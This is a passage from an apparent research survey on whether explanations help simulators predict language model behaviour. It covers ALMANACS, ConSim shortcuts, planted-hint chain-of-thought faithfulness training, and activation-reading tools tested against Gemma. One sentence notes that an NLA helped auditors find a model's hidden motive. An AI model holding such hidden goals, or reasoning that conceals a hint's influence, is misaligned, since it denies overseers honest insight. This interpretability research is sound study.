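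The score also becomes unstable when nearly all the explanations leak. Hase, Zhang and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. They don't consider this a fault, because a good explanation often makes the conclusion obvious. But at 97%, only 30 of 1,000 explanations don't leak, and three more correct predictions among those 30 would raise the adjusted score by five points. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) makes a similar objection, that frequent leakage may make the averaging ineffective.

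### Language models in place of people

Counterfactual tests are expensive to run with people because each explanation needs many judgements. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore also used language models as simulators. Its human annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge for anything it left out. This rule is sensible, but a correct prediction may depend more on the annotator's knowledge than on the explanation.

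Mills and colleagues designed their benchmark, ALMANACS, to make such knowledge less useful. It consists of yes-or-no questions without an objectively correct answer, on 12 topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions. GPT-4 had to predict the probability that a smaller model would answer "yes". For each test question, GPT-4's prompt included the ten most similar training questions and the smaller model's answers to them. In some runs, the prompt also included explanations of those answers. It never included an explanation of the test answer, so the explanations could not leak that answer.

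They tried four kinds of explanation: a similar question with a clearly different answer, the model's own account of its reasoning, and two kinds of list naming the most influential words. None of the four reliably helped. The score was the KL divergence between the predicted and true answer probabilities, so lower is better. For one model, it averaged 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it averaged 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

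To check whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with an artificial one that added up five weighted scores. The divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of which blanks mattered, and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could evidently apply explanations this simple. But it also had far more room to improve than with the two real models, where its predictions were already fairly close.

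Ten people then predicted the answers to a sample of the questions. Overall, explanations did not clearly help them either, although some explanations helped with hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted the answers better than the people did on almost every topic where the two were compared.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

ConSim, an automated test that Poché and others published in 2025, measures whether concept-based explanations help a language model simulate a text classifier. The simulator gets 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, then predicts the classifier's output on 20 more. The explanations list the concepts that matter most for each class, and sometimes for each example. Half of the classifier's predictions in the sample are wrong, so a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 50%.

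*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six datasets with four simulators of up to about 15 billion parameters, and added word-importance scores and written rationales. It broadly reproduced the original ranking of methods, in which SAEs were near the top. With three of the simulators, concept explanations generally raised accuracy by only one to three points, and rationales did not reliably help. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly did worse with explanations than without.

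The simulators seem to have relied mainly on their own ability to do the classifier's task. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, they scored above 70% on several datasets. Because the classifier was wrong on half the sample, a simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors to score 70%, so the same texts must often have misled both. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators classified more than 90% of the reviews correctly with the same information, but they agreed with the classifier only about half the time because half of its predictions were wrong.

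The content of the explanations made surprisingly little difference. For a classifier that had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both led to an average score of 71.2%. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where the simulator disagreed, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on fine distinctions between emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own judgement was less useful.

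One version of ConSim blocks this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another. They added an "explanation" that only names the class, for example by giving Class_0 the concept "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier works, but the simulator can use it to work out what the label means and then recognise surgeons on its own.

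This baseline scored only 0.2 points above no explanation when the class names were visible. When the names were hidden, it scored higher than every other method, 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 above the SAE. An explanation can therefore get the top score on the supposedly stricter version of the test without describing the classifier at all.

Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in every test with hidden labels and sampling more of the classifier's errors. If 80% of the sample were errors, always giving the correct label would score only 20%. They also advise choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, using several capable simulators and reporting each one separately, and repeating the test often enough to measure the size of the effect. A stronger simulator might follow explanations more closely than the ones tested, but it would also be better at solving the task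 without the explanations.

### Reasoning and planted hints

A model's own reasoning can make its later answers much easier to predict. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

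| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| A fluent rewrite of the influential evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

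These gains are large compared with ConSim's, but much of the information was about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other models' answers. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", only a Western one, which would help an observer predict any careful reader's answer.

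Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to predict, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In one setting, the prompt contained a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and a simulator had to predict the model's answer without the hint. Training raised the simulator's score by 35 points on a measure that combines how often it detects a hint's influence with how often it avoids false alarms.

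In the other setting, a language model wrote varied follow-up questions, for example by swapping "most" for "least". Hase and Potts kept only the questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so a simulator that solved the task itself would mispredict the model. Training raised accuracy by only two points in this setting. A planted hint is an unusually easy case because the reasoning only has to show whether one known sentence mattered.

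### Tools that read activations

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations help predict the effects of editing a prompt. The tests began with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after an investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

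From many such experiments they built a test of 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, they counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. A language model read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

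- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- an NLA
- an SAE, with automatically written explanations of the 15 most active latents at each chosen token

The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
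| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for Gemma when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more tool calls or more tokens per call. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. Three of the four researchers had also worked on NLAs, so it is unlikely that the tools failed because the researchers had no interest in making them succeed.

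The tools changed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

One failure involved a request about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that Gemma had come up with the name on its own and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

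The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Of the 479 true claims the researchers examined, NLA descriptions explicitly named the cause for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

By contrast, the NLA helped auditors identify Haiku's hidden motive. Narrow training like Haiku's often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, so an unexpected topic is a clue. In ordinary conversations, the cause of the model's behavior is usually in the prompt, which the predictor is already given.

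Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs add as a source of hypotheses. They described four puzzling behaviours from the original NLA paper to two older Claude models, including the Russian answers to English questions, without revealing the causes. For every behaviour, both models named the reported cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

The negative result has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because an intervention would nearly amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit. The activations may not contain the causal connection, or the tools may fail to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for the first possibility. Giving NLAs activations from more layers and tokens improved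 most of their scores, but not the one for detecting the influence of a misleading hint.

Training on the outcomes of such experiments worked better than consulting the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of claims about its own behaviour, after which it predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did from the conversation. But Llama 3.1 8B did just as well as Qwen when trained on the same claims about Qwen, and Qwen likewise matched Llama on claims about Llama. Neither model appeared to use privileged knowledge of its own workings.

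### Correct outputs from an unknown process

Llama was able to predict Qwen's outputs after learning from records of Qwen's behaviour, without access to its activations. This shows that correctly predicting an output reveals little about the process behind it. If two processes always give the same outputs, as different sorting algorithms do, telling them apart requires testing their intermediate values.

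General knowledge helps a simulator less with predicting activations than with predicting outputs. A strong language model can often guess the next word that Pythia will predict without any explanation of Pythia's latents. It can't guess when latent 17,204 is active without a description, because the number doesn't indicate what the latent responds to. The latents resemble ConSim's hidden class labels in this respect.

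They are open to the same shortcut. A simulator given the explanation "promotes feminine pronouns" can use it to choose among its own predictions, much as it can use the concept "surgeon" to work out what Class_0 means. The controls with no explanation or a shuffled one would not detect this, because the simulator needs the right label to take the shortcut. Another run could cut each explanation to one or two words, such as "feminine pronouns". If the network performed equally well with those predictions, the rest of the explanation would have contributed nothing.

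A reader can fail to predict outputs even when the explanations of latents are right. Predicting what an edit will do also requires knowing how the later layers respond to the changed latents, which the network computes itself in the substitution test. A dictionary's explanations could therefore pass that test and still not help with Karvonen and colleagues' claims.

An experimenter could combine the two tests by simulating the latents on both the original and the edited prompt, then running the rest of the network on each set of values. Suppose a latent in Gemma represented a numerical range and caused the mistake about randomNum. A simulator with a good explanation should predict a high value when the parameters are "max" and "min" and a low one when they are "a" and "b". Gemma should then make the mistake only with the first set of simulated values.
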